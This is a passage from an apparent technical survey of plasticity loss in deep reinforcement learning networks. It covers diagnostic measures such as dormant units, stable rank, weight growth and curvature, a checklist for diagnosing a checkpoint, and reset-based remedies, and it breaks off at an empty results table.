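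*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) cites a rival explanation for all of this from Hussing and colleagues (2024), who attributed primacy bias to diverging value predictions. Early in training, an agent has tried few of the possible actions, but its targets depend on the predicted values of actions it hasn't tried. If one of those predictions is too high, the targets built on it are too high. The network learns the inflated targets and its predictions rise again, with no real reward to correct them. A hundred thousand updates on 100 transitions would give this loop many chances to repeat.

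Nikishin and colleagues saw such divergence themselves. In one example, where a simulated walker had to stand, the predicted values had not returned to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps.

The two explanations can both be true, since Bordne and Biedenkapp treat diverging values as one mechanism that can cause a severe loss of plasticity. But the explanations point to different remedies. If the network has overfitted its early data, the developer needs to erase what it learned from them, whereas if its values diverge, the developer needs to keep its predictions in bounds.

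### Falling capacity to fit new targets

Heavy priming shows that training can damage an agent, but the agent's score is an indirect measure of what its network can still learn. Lyle and colleagues measured this more directly and named its decline capacity loss. In their procedure, a researcher draws a random target function f, trains the network on it for a fixed number of updates and measures the squared error that remains:

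C = average of (g(x) − f(x))²

In this formula, g is the network after the extra training, and the average runs over many inputs x and many random functions f. A higher C means the network is worse at fitting new targets.

The researchers chose target functions that didn't depend on the network's current state because a test using the agent's own targets could be misleading. In a game that almost never gives a reward, nearly all of those targets are close to zero, so a network that could output only zero would fit them almost perfectly.

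They first tried the procedure on 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Each network learned 30 tasks in a row, and each task was to reproduce a randomly initialized network's outputs on those pictures. The smaller networks finished each new task with more error than the last. Networks with around a million weights, which is a lot for 1,000 pictures, got better at later tasks. Some larger networks that kept their capacity on easy target functions lost it when the targets had less structure, so a network that is large enough for one series of tasks may be too small for a harder one.

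This experiment changed only the target outputs, as the shuffled-label tests did, so it is closer to a change of objective than a sequence of new images is.

Lyle and colleagues then tested agents that had learned to play Atari games. They took checkpoints from three kinds of agents and trained copies on random target functions. In most games, later checkpoints were on average "modestly worse" than earlier ones at fitting these functions.

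The problem was worse in games with sparse rewards. Until an agent finds a reward, all its targets are near zero, and its network can come to represent every state in nearly the same way. When the agent does find a reward, the network can't easily give the rewarded state a different value from the others. In a version of Pong modified to make rewards rarer, one unlucky agent made progress only after its network had recovered from this condition.

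### Moving agents between Atari games

Lyle and colleagues probed agents that played a single game. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) instead trained one agent on a sequence of Atari games. The agent was Rainbow, which combines several improvements on Q-learning and was among the best performers of its type on Atari. It played each game for 20 million frames, cycled through the games repeatedly, and kept its weights and replay buffer throughout. The longest experiments took 50 days and covered 2 billion frames.

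Rainbow did fairly well on its first visit to each of five games. On later visits it learned more slowly, usually ended with a lower score than before, and eventually stopped improving within a visit. Similar declines occurred with ten games, with visits of 10 million or 50 million frames, and with DQN, a simpler agent.

Rainbow forgot each game between visits, which explains why it had to start over. An agent that only forgot would relearn the game each time to the level it reached on its first visit. Rainbow fell below that level, which suggests that it had also lost plasticity.

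Abbas and colleagues used the learning curve from the first visit, repeated at every switch, as their baseline instead of training an agent that started over each time. This is reasonable because a fully reset agent would on average reproduce that curve. But such an agent would also begin with an empty buffer and a fresh optimizer, so Rainbow's weights may not explain the whole gap. The leftover buffer probably mattered little, because buffers in Atari experiments typically hold only a million frames, a twentieth of one visit.

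The most direct evidence is how little the weights changed. In the game Alien, Rainbow's weights changed only 20% as much on the tenth visit as on the first, compared with 75% for an agent that had played only Alien for the same number of frames. Rainbow's weights changed this little even though it still had plenty to learn, since its loss had grown large by then.

The researchers also tried a milder change, in which the agent stayed with one game and cycled through different modes of it. The results differed by game:

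| Game | Result when the agent returned to a mode |
|---|---|
| Breakout | Clear loss of plasticity, worst in four of the ten modes |
| Freeway | Faster recovery and better scores than on earlier visits |
| Space Invaders | Steady performance in all modes but one |

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to return a ball. Most of the modes with the greatest losses also let the player catch or steer the ball, so the effects of an action varied more between modes. This resembles the early word-learning results, in which late words were harder to learn only when they had little in common with the early ones. Abbas and colleagues caution that it is hard to predict which tasks are similar enough for earlier training to help.

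They averaged their results over only five runs because each took so long, and they claim to show only that such failures can happen, not that they always will.

### The simulated ant

Dohare and colleagues ran many more repetitions and used a different algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains on data the current policy recently collected. Its buffer is much smaller than that of SAC or Rainbow, so it doesn't keep training on its earliest experiences. Developers also use PPO to train language models on human feedback.

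The agent controlled the eight joints of a simulated ant-like robot. The reward grew with the distance the robot moved forward and shrank with large actions and hard contacts. Each attempt, or episode, lasted up to 1,000 steps and ended early if the robot jumped too high.

In the first experiment, the researchers changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor every 2 million steps. They drew each value from between 0.02 and 2 on a logarithmic scale, so about half were below 0.2. To walk as fast as possible, the agent has to relearn its gait after each change. Over 100 runs, PPO performed well until the first change and then got worse with each later one.

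Part of the decline came from the optimizer, because Adam's two running averages adapt at different speeds. PPO did much better when the researchers made both averages adapt at the same rate, but it still declined after the first two changes.

In the second experiment, the friction stayed constant for 50 million steps. Standard PPO improved for about 3 million steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. These results are averages over 30 runs. Standard PPO also deteriorated with two other simulated robots, in runs of up to 100 million steps.

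Researchers typically stop such experiments at 3 million steps, about when the ant's performance began to decline, so a standard evaluation would have shown successful learning.

The drop in score shows that the agent forgot a good policy, but forgetting alone can't explain why it never got it back. A fresh network had learned to walk within about 3 million steps, whereas the old one didn't relearn in some 30 million more steps on the same reward after it began to fail every episode. The old agent may also have tried a narrower range of movements than a fresh one, which would have given it worse data. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units each, so the timing of the collapse is weak evidence about large models.

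### When the loss happens

The ant's collapse suggests that damage builds up slowly with training. Bordne and Biedenkapp tracked plasticity during training and found a different pattern.

They trained SAC agents for a million steps on three simulated robot tasks and added random noise to the agents' observations or actions. They used noise because it should hurt an agent with primacy bias more than one without it. Random errors that average zero should cancel out over many samples if the network gives every sample equal weight, but the errors in early samples don't cancel if those samples count for more. At intervals, they measured the critic's plasticity with the sine-based probing task from the previous section.

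On the two harder tasks, running on four legs and walking as a humanoid, with the strongest observation noise and 4 updates per step, plasticity fell most in the very early stages of training. Noise made the fall worse.

Bordne and Biedenkapp restarted some of their agents with fresh networks every 200,000 steps but kept the replay buffers. These networks also lost plasticity after each restart, but the drop became smaller each time. A fresh network has no training history, so the total time since training began can't account for its loss. The buffer was larger and more varied at each restart, which may explain why the drops became smaller. Bordne and Biedenkapp didn't test this directly, but it fits the priming experiments, in which a fresh network succeeded when it could start from a full buffer.

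The number of training steps may be a poor guide to how much plasticity a network has lost. An early checkpoint isn't automatically a safe place to restart from, since the worst damage may already have happened by then.

The result doesn't rule out plasticity loss that builds up slowly. All the SAC runs ended after a million steps, well before the point where the ant's performance began to fall, and SAC and PPO use their data very differently. An agent could lose plasticity early from training on too little data, and again much later. The evidence on timing also comes from only two tasks, with five runs per setting.

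The results were different on the third and easiest task, running on two legs. Observation noise left the networks more plastic on average, but the more plastic agents scored slightly worse. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that noise kept the agents from settling early on a simple solution. Low plasticity doesn't hurt an agent that has already learned what it needs, but it could matter a great deal if the reward later changed.

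### Why the causes are hard to separate

An agent's data depend on its behaviour, so it may fail either because its network can't learn or because the agent never tries the actions that would teach it something. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) calls this ambiguity the exploration confounder.

Loss of plasticity is easy to confuse with poor exploration. Researchers had treated Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, as a standard test of exploration. When Lyle and colleagues added a penalty that kept some of the network's outputs close to their initial values, an agent with a very simple exploration rule began to make progress, having previously scored zero throughout. Poor exploration therefore can't have been the only obstacle.

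Diverging value estimates are another confounder. With strong observation noise, the plain SAC agent's value estimates diverged on the four-legged running task but not on the humanoid task. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that this instability causes catastrophic failures, while loss of plasticity alone tends to cause gradual ones. Researchers can't tell from an agent's final score which problem occurred. Yet Maheshwari and colleagues, like several teams before them, use performance as a stand-in for plasticity because nobody has identified the underlying cause of plasticity loss.

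Results also vary more from run to run than in supervised learning, and they depend on many design choices, such as the size of the buffer and whether the agent learns a value function. Dohare and colleagues concede that this makes evidence from reinforcement learning less definitive. Findings may also not carry over between types of algorithm. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) studied agents that learn only from their current policy's data. They found that plasticity loss was pervasive when the environment changed, and that several remedies from other settings failed for these agents.

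Researchers can avoid the exploration confounder by recording an agent's training and turning it into a fixed series of supervised problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* does this with the Atari game Up n Down. An agent played for 200 million frames, and the researchers saved its policy every 10 million. They trained a network to predict the value of each saved policy in turn. The network lost plasticity even though it had no influence on its training data.

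This type of test isolates the network but leaves out the agent's behaviour, which also matters when a developer changes the reward. A network might learn well from a fixed dataset even though the agent's policy has become so settled that the agent seldom tries the actions the new reward favours.

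## Finding out what has gone wrong inside the network

A probe can show that a network has become worse at learning, but not why, and a developer needs to know why to repair it. Researchers looking for the cause have measured how active the units are, how much they duplicate one another, how large the weights have grown, and how the loss changes when the weights change. All of these tend to change as a network loses plasticity, but for each one, researchers have also found networks in which it is misleading.

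### Units that have gone quiet

A ReLU unit is dead if its weighted sum is negative for every input, so it always outputs 0. The slope of ReLU is 0 for negative sums, so no correction passes through the unit and its incoming weights stop changing. This is an extreme form of the entrenchment that Zevin and Seidenberg described. The corrections to its outgoing weights are proportional to its output, so those weights stop changing too. A unit that responds only faintly has a milder form of the same problem.

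Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined a score that covers both cases:

score = unit's mean absolute activity / average of that quantity over all units in the layer

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. Suppose a layer has four units with mean absolute activities of 0.02, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.98. The layer's average is 1, so dividing by it leaves each unit's score equal to its activity. No unit is dormant at a threshold of 0.01, but the first is dormant at 0.025, which makes a quarter of the layer dormant.

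Dividing each unit's activity by the layer average makes scores comparable across layers, but it hides some failures. If every unit's activity in a layer falls to a hundredth of its former level, the average falls by the same factor and the scores stay the same.

Other researchers count inactive units differently. *Plasticine* (2025) gives a formula for the share of units with an output above 0, and Dohare and colleagues counted units that were active less than 1% of the time. A unit that outputs 100 for one input in 200 and 0 for the rest has a mean activity of 0.5. In a layer whose average is 1, it isn't dormant by Sokar's score, but Dohare's team would have counted it as inactive. Figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

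Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units rose steadily while DQN agents learned Atari games. To find out why, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. With fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell during training. When they shuffled the labels periodically, the number rose, with a sharp increase at each shuffle.

The researchers then trained an agent on a fixed collection of recorded play, which kept its inputs constant while its targets still changed. Dormant units kept accumulating. When the researchers used fixed random targets instead, the number of dormant units fell. Changing targets therefore seem to be the main cause. This is relevant to retargeting because a new objective changes the targets but may leave the inputs much the same.

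In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, a small network memorized random labels for MNIST pictures, and the researchers then reshuffled the labels. At first, the network mostly lowered its confidence in the old answers. While it did so, the corrections tended to push a first-layer unit's sum in the same direction for every input, and many units died. Some recovered once the network began to fit the new labels. A count of dead units taken just after a change of objective will therefore be higher than one taken later, even if there is no permanent damage.

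The optimizer can make loss of plasticity much worse. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that after labels were reshuffled, Adam's oversized updates killed most of the ReLU units in a small network. Increasing a small constant in Adam's denominator and letting its average of squared gradients adapt faster prevented this.

Sokar and colleagues also tested whether networks with many dormant units learn worse. They trained a DQN agent with four times the usual number of updates per step, which produced many dormant units. They then trained its network and a fresh one to copy the outputs of a successful agent. The fresh network kept improving, while the old one got worse throughout. This is good evidence that the old network had lost plasticity, but weaker evidence that dormant units caused this loss, because heavy training had changed the rest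 of the network too.

In Dohare's experiments, the number of inactive units rose rapidly in the CIFAR-100 network as it fell behind, and most units in the ant's network became dormant. But Lyle and colleagues found in 2023 that networks often lose plasticity without any saturated units, meaning units stuck where their activation function is flat. The dormancy score also fails to detect the opposite problem, in which a ReLU unit's sum is positive for every input and the unit passes it on unchanged. A network with too many of these units, which *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* calls "zombie units", can compute little more than a linear network can.

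Juliani and Ash found that the number of dead units and the size of the weights both correlated with their agents' reward. Weight size accounted for the predictive power of the dead units, which suggests that dead units were partly a by-product of weight growth.

### Units that duplicate one another

A layer can also lose plasticity while all its units stay active, if they all respond to the same things. Researchers measure this with the stable rank. They record the layer's activity as a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and compute the table's singular values, which give the amount of activity along each of its independent directions, from largest to smallest. The stable rank is the number of directions that together account for more than 99% of the total:

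stable rank = smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_q) > 0.99

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value and q is the number of singular values. If a layer of four units has singular values of 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5, the first two make up 90% of their sum and the first three 99.5%, so the stable rank is 3. If the values are 98, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the stable rank is 2, although the layer still has four active units.

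Redundant units give the next layer little extra to work with because it uses only weighted sums of its inputs. If two units always have the same activity *a*, they contribute w₁*a* + w₂*a* = (w₁ + w₂)*a*, which one unit could supply. If a new task depends on a distinction that the layer's activity doesn't represent, later layers can't recover it, and the network has to learn new features in its earlier layers.

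The name "stable rank" doesn't always refer to the 99% formula. *SimBa* (2024) counts the singular values above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1, a layer with singular values of 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5 has a rank of 3. If every activation becomes ten times larger, the count rises to 4, although the units are no more diverse. The 99% formula gives 3 in both cases.

By the 99% formula, stable rank fell as plasticity did in both of Dohare's experiments, on CIFAR-100 and on the simulated ant. To test whether falling rank causes the loss, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, added a penalty that kept the rank high. They trained networks on 1,280 MNIST pictures and shuffled the labels at every new task. Between tasks 5 and 10, the rank of the penalized network rose, but so did its error. In the same setting, a network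 with tanh units, which squash any sum into the range from −1 to 1, lost rank without losing plasticity. (On the full MNIST set, tanh networks did lose plasticity.)

A network's internal activity can have a high rank even when the network cannot learn a new task. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) constructed a mathematical example using a small ReLU network with output weights of zero. With 100 possible inputs, its internal activity has a rank of 98, close to the maximum. But the network responds identically to two of the inputs. The new task requires an output of 1 for one of them, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. The corrections from the two inputs cancel exactly, so gradient descent never changes a weight. A sufficiently wide network with random hidden weights would very probably remove almost all of the loss in one step.

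The researchers chose the task to fit the network's one weakness, and such an exact match is unlikely in ordinary training. Still, the example shows why rank alone is not enough. Rank describes the network's activity without regard to the task, and a new objective may depend on a distinction that the network has lost.

### Weights that have grown too large

Weights usually grow during training. How this affects learning depends on whether the network has normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them to a standard size. If every weight feeding into such a layer triples, the layer's output stays the same. Only the direction of the weights matters, so an update affects the output only if it changes that direction.

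The effective learning rate measures how far an update can turn the weights. For weights of length ‖θ‖ and a learning rate η, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, define it as

- η / ‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent
- η / ‖θ‖ when the optimizer divides each gradient by its own length

Suppose the weights grow to three times their length. A step of a given size now changes the output only a third as much, so the gradient is a third as large. The resulting smaller step also turns the longer weights only a third as far as it would have turned the shorter ones. Together, these effects cut the effective learning rate to a ninth of its original value. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, which approximately cancels the effect of the smaller gradient, so its effective learning rate falls only to a third.

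A sideways step of 0.1 turns a weight vector of length 1 by about 5.7 degrees. After the vector has tripled in length, the same training signal turns it by about 1.9 degrees under Adam and 0.6 degrees under plain gradient descent.

Without normalization, growing weights make the output more sensitive to each weight, so gradients grow and training becomes unstable. Lyle and colleagues trained a small image network with and without normalization on random CIFAR-10 labels, which they replaced 500 times. The gradients of the outputs grew to unstable values without normalization and shrank sharply with it. Both versions got worse at learning new labels as their weights grew.

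The researchers then rescaled the normalized network's weights to their original length after every task. This did not change the network's outputs, but the network kept learning new labels as well as a randomly initialized one, even after hundreds of tasks. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only the size of the weights. They acknowledge, however, that random labels are an artificial task.

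A falling effective learning rate isn't always harmful. Lyle and colleagues found that agents needed a small enough rate to learn some parts of a value function, so an agent whose weights never grew could learn the task less well. The decline becomes a problem when the rate gets too small for what the network still has to learn, as may happen when a developer changes the objective late in training.

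Weight size is also an unreliable symptom. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) reports steadily growing weights in a deep linear network that lost no plasticity. Weights can also stay constant because a network has stopped learning. According to *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, a network whose units are all saturated passes on no gradients, so its weights don't change.

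### The shape of the loss surface

The previous measurements describe parts of the network, whereas curvature describes the loss surface that training moves down. The Hessian, a matrix of the loss's second derivatives with one entry for each pair of weights, shows how the slope of this surface changes as the weights change. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, and an eigenvalue near 0 means the slope barely changes in that direction.

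Lewandowski and colleagues proposed that networks lose plasticity because they lose directions of curvature. At the start of each new task, they counted the directions that accounted for 99% of the Hessian's total curvature, using the same rule as for stable rank. This number fell along with plasticity in every setting they tried. They had to approximate the Hessian from the gradients of individual examples, because the full Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries.

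Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, explain why this would slow learning. They analysed a simplified ReLU network in which only the first layer's weights change and each unit's on or off state for a given input stays fixed. The network's error on a task then splits into independent components, each with its own eigenvalue λ. These eigenvalues come from a close approximation to the Hessian. At a learning rate of η, the share of a component that remains after K steps is

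(1 − ηλ)^K

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 training steps, an error component with λ = 0.1 shrinks to less than 0.01% of its starting size, so the network learns that part of the task almost completely. A component with λ = 0.001 keeps about 90% of its size. Removing 99% of a component in 1,000 steps requires a λ of at least 0.046.

Prakash and colleagues call directions above such a threshold fast and the rest slow. Spectral collapse occurs when most directions become slow. If the errors on a new task lie mainly in slow directions, the network can't learn it in the steps allowed. It could still succeed with more steps, but the component with λ = 0.001 would need about 46,000 to shrink by 99%. This view of lost plasticity is useful for estimating how much training retargeting would take, since the network can still learn the new objective but needs many times the training.

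A few very steep directions slow training further by limiting the learning rate. Gradient descent overshoots in any direction where the eigenvalue λ exceeds 2/η, so a learning rate η of 0.1 works only while the largest eigenvalue is below 20. If that eigenvalue rises to 200, the learning rate has to fall below 0.01, and every slow component takes at least ten times as long. Lyle and colleagues (2023) compared gradient training with random changes of the same size to the weights. Gradient training produced the steeper surface, so the steepening isn't just a result of moving away from the initial weights.

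Prakash and colleagues saw the collapse in networks trained on Continual ImageNet, where the Hessian had a broad range of positive eigenvalues at task 50 but only a few clearly above zero by task 300. Across tasks, networks with more curvature at the start tended to reach higher accuracy. For permuted MNIST, they proved that rearranging the pixels doesn't change the relevant eigenvalues of a newly initialized, infinitely wide network. The collapse they observed in ordinary networks must therefore come from earlier training, not from the rearrangement.

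The curvature explanation has exceptions too. *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt, 2025) describes a network trained with a penalty on large weights. Its Hessian kept a high rank, but its accuracy collapsed to about 10%. Another network, trained with a penalty that kept its weights distributed as they were at the start, had a similarly stable rank and an accuracy of about 65%. The result is notable because Lewandowski had earlier proposed the curvature explanation.

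### Regions that gradient descent cannot leave

Gradient descent cannot always repair a network's dead or redundant units, even when better features would lower the loss. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*. They describe regions of weight space in which every gradient points along the region, so once the weights are inside, gradient training keeps them there, whatever the task.

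Frozen units create one kind of region in weight space where some weights stop changing. If the slope of a unit's activation function is 0 for every input, as in a dead ReLU unit, its incoming weights receive no gradient updates.

Cloned units can also limit what a network is able to learn. Two hidden units with the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights produce the same output for every input and receive the same corrections, so each update changes them identically and they remain copies. This also applies to groups of units whose individual weights differ, as long as certain sums of weights between the groups match. A layer of 1,000 units made up of 100 groups of ten clones can therefore compute only what a layer of 100 units could.

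The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Frozen units must have a slope of exactly 0 on every input they encounter, including inputs from the new task.
- Clones must match exactly.
- The result holds for plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam, but only if the optimizer's running averages start when the cloning does.
- Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, can break some of the matches between clones.

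Joudaki and colleagues tested the theory by training a small network, copying its units to build a wider one, and training both further. The wide network could still do only what the small one could, whether trained with Adam or plain gradient descent. In simple networks, a single step with added noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough for the copies to start separating. Dropout, which randomly turns off units during training, also separated them. Vision transformers, a type of image network, could leave this limited state with a little noise but stayed close to it.

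These experiments show that the traps exist, but the researchers put the networks in them on purpose. Ordinary training usually includes some dropout, weight decay or other disturbance, so a real network is more likely to be near a trap, where learning would be slow but possible, than exactly inside one. Joudaki and colleagues note that the traps often seem to be unstable, and leave a full analysis of this for later work.

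They also argue that ordinary training pushes networks toward the traps. Compressing activity into a few directions often helps a network generalize on its current task, but it also makes units more alike. If they are right, some of the training that improves a network on its current objective also makes it harder to train on a new one.

A ReLU unit that has stopped learning because it outputs zero on all the old images can start learning again if it responds to some of the new ones. Recovery is less likely when the objective changes but the inputs stay the same. Units above the first layer might still recover if the layers below them change, but first-layer units would not.

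### Predicting plasticity from a checkpoint

Researchers first used most of these measurements to explain losses of plasticity they had already observed. Wang and colleagues asked whether the measurements could predict how well a checkpoint would learn. They scored each checkpoint by its k-step gain, the share of its starting loss removed in k steps, and compared how well different measurements predicted the checkpoints' ranking.

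They also proposed a new measure, optimization readiness, which uses the gradient on the new task:

optimization readiness = (|g|² / L) × (|g|² / (|g|² + V))

Here L is the network's loss on the task, |g| is the length of the gradient over all the task's data, and V is the average squared distance between that gradient and the gradients of the small batches used in training. The first factor is large if the gradient is large relative to the remaining loss. The second is close to 1 if the small-batch gradients point in similar directions, and close to 0 if they mostly point in different directions.

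Suppose |g|² is 4, the loss is 2 and V is 12. The first factor is 2 and the second is 4/16, so the readiness is 0.5. Batches four times as large would cut V to 3 and raise the readiness to about 1.14, with no change to the network.

Wang and colleagues proved that optimization readiness sets a lower limit on the gain from one step, provided that the loss surface is smooth and the learning rate is small enough. In their experiments, they saved checkpoints throughout long training sequences and checked how often each measure correctly picked the more trainable of two checkpoints. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results for 100 steps were:

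| Measure | Drifting strings of bits | Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Effective rank of the activity | 70.4% | 87.3% |
| Number of directions of curvature | 74.6% | 71.7% |
| Share of active units | 67.9% | 39.1% |

On permuted MNIST, the share of active units predicted trainability worse than chance, since checkpoints with more active units were usually less trainable. The rank of the activity predicted it nearly as well as optimization readiness there, but much worse on the drifting strings.

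Optimization readiness has an advantage partly because it uses the gradient on the new task, which determines the first step of learning. Computing it therefore requires data for the new objective. This is rarely an obstacle when a developer is planning to retarget a system, and on the drifting strings the measure stayed accurate with only 10 examples.

It is unclear how far the result extends. The networks had at most three hidden layers of 100 units, the tasks were all supervised, and 100 steps is far short of a full fine-tuning run. Wang and colleagues measured the gain with plain gradient descent. Adam enlarges weak gradients, so a checkpoint that scores badly might still learn reasonably well with it. The gain measures trainability, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the network will generalize.

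### Why one symptom is not enough

Measures can fail to track plasticity because they are poor, or because networks lose plasticity for more than one reason. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues tested weight size, the rank of the weights, the rank of the activity and the number of dead units, and found that each was linked to higher plasticity in some tasks and lower plasticity in others.

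*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* explains this pattern by showing that several mechanisms can act independently, including dead units, units that have become linear, growing weights and large targets. In an experiment on target size, the researchers trained a network to output random numbers shifted by a constant, then gave it new random numbers to learn. The larger the constant in the first task, the worse the network learned the second, even though the first task's targets never changed. The network had come to represent the constant along one direction of its activity, which dominated the others.

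Reinforcement learning agents can run into this problem just by performing well. If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step and its discount factor is 0.99, the correct value is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 in every state. A developer who checked only dead units and weight size could miss this cause.

Fixing one cause of plasticity loss leaves the others in place. A leaky ReLU unit can't become permanently inactive, because it lets a small signal through when its input is negative, but Lewandowski and colleagues found that networks made of such units still lost plasticity. Baveja and colleagues compared two leaky ReLU networks with different slopes for negative inputs. The weights grew by similar amounts in both networks, and the largest curvature of the loss rose in both, but only one network lost the ability to learn.

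Different causes can leave networks in a similar state. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* compared the gradients of a network's outputs on 64 examples, which show how each example would change the weights. In a fresh network, these gradients were fairly distinct. In three networks that had lost plasticity, one through large targets, one through dead units and one with leaky ReLU units, the gradients overlapped much more, so a step that corrected one example disturbed the answers to many others. This comparison can confirm that a network has lost plasticity, but it doesn't identify the cause, which determines the remedy.

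### An order for checking

It makes sense to start with the checks that are easy to run and point to a specific remedy. None of these measures has a universal threshold for a healthy network, so a developer should compare each one with its value at an earlier checkpoint of the same network, using the same inputs.

1. Train copies of both checkpoints on the new objective with a fresh optimizer and several learning rates. If the later one learns as well as the earlier one, the weights aren't the problem.
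2. Compute the gradient on the new objective's data and how much it varies between batches. If it is strong but noisy, try larger batches before changing the network. If it is weak compared with the loss, look inside the network.
3. In each layer, count the units that never respond, those that rarely respond and those that always do. Record the layer's average activity too, because the dormancy score doesn't show a fall across the whole layer.
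4. Compare the size of the weights layer by layer. Where normalization cancels the scale of the weights, shrink them to their earlier size in a copy and train it again. If the copy now learns well, weight growth was the cause.
5. Compute the stable rank with the same formula for both checkpoints. Dead units lower it as well, so a fall points to duplicated units only if most units are still active.
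6. Estimate the curvature, or the overlap between gradients, on a small sample of examples. These measurements take the most computation and are hardest to turn into a remedy, so they are mainly useful when the earlier checks have found nothing.

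## Restoring learning ability by resetting parts of the network

A newly initialized network has no dead units, duplicated units or oversized weights, so the simplest way to repair a network that learns badly is to reset some of its weights to new random values. This erases whatever those weights stored. Resetting the whole network removes every internal cause of lost plasticity but also erases everything it learned, while replacing one idle unit erases almost nothing but may leave most of the damage in place.

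### Resetting whole networks or their last layers

In their 2022 work on primacy bias, Nikishin and colleagues used the coarsest method, which resets the last few layers of an agent's networks, or all layers, to new random weights at fixed intervals. Training then continues with the same replay buffer. The developer chooses how many layers to reset and how often.

The experiments tested resets on three agents. SPR learned Atari games, SAC learned to control simulated robots from measurements of their state, and DrQ learned similar control tasks from images.

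| Agent | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

On the Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The robot tasks have a maximum score of 1,000. Each figure comes from the best settings the researchers found for that agent, with or without resets.

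How many layers to reset depends on the task. Resetting all of SPR's network noticeably lowered its score, whereas SAC did well with a complete reset. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that an Atari agent's early layers hold a lot of knowledge about how to interpret the screen, which is hard to relearn. They recommend 3 to 10 resets per training run. The first reset helped most, and on some tasks it was enough.

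The benefit also depends heavily on the replay ratio. For SAC, the scores were:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, resets seem to have made SAC worse, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. SAC's best score with resets, 656, was 31% above its best without them, but it required nine times as many updates per step. Resets therefore suit developers with plenty of computing power and little new experience to train on.

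An agent can recover from a complete reset of its network because it keeps its replay buffer. On a simulated running task that SAC could already solve, SAC's score dropped after each reset but returned to its old level within a few thousand steps. At 32 updates per step, 3,000 steps include 96,000 updates, so the recovery took little new experience but a lot of computation. The new network has a large, varied buffer from the start, as in the experiment with the failing agent's data. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch.

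Resets can also repair existing damage. On the simulated walker task where an agent's value predictions had diverged, the same kind of agent with resets learned a nearly optimal policy.

### Keeping a trained network in control

Right after a reset, an agent acts almost at random, which is harmless in a simulation but could be dangerous in a vehicle or a real robot. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, avoid most of the drop in performance by training several agents on a shared replay buffer and resetting them in turn. With two agents, each reset every 200,000 steps, one agent starts over every 100,000 steps while the other keeps what it has learned.

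At each step, every agent proposes an action, and the agent that has gone longest without a reset estimates the value of each proposal. The probability of choosing agent k's action is

p_k = exp(Q_k / α) / (exp(Q_1 / α) + … + exp(Q_N / α)), with α = β / max(Q_1, …, Q_N)

Here Q_k is the estimated value of agent k's action, N is the number of agents, and β is a constant that the developer sets.

Suppose β is 50. If the older agent's action has an estimated value of 50 and the newly reset agent's action has an estimated value of 40, α is 1 and the newly reset agent's action is chosen about once in 22,000 steps. If the values are 10 and 8, α is 5 and the newly reset agent's action is chosen 40% of the time. The protection is therefore weak when the estimated values are small, for example early in training.

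Kim and colleagues tested the ensemble on nine robot-control tasks, 26 Atari games and five grid-world tasks. It did better than both the plain algorithm and periodic resets, even at low replay ratios, where periodic resets help little. In a test with an explicit safety limit, it also broke the limit less often than periodic resets did. Its drawback is the extra computation needed to train several agents.

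AltNet, the method of Maheshwari and colleagues, uses two networks so that a newly reset network never controls the agent. The active network controls the agent while the passive one trains on the data that the active one collects. At fixed intervals, AltNet resets the active network and makes it passive, and the other network takes over. The networks swap every 100,000 steps with one update per step and every 25,000 steps with four, so in both cases a reset network makes 100,000 updates before it acts.

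The researchers compared AltNet with plain SAC, periodic resets and a two-agent version of the ensemble on four simulated robot tasks. The average return over the whole of training was:

| Updates per step | SAC | Periodic resets | Ensemble | AltNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
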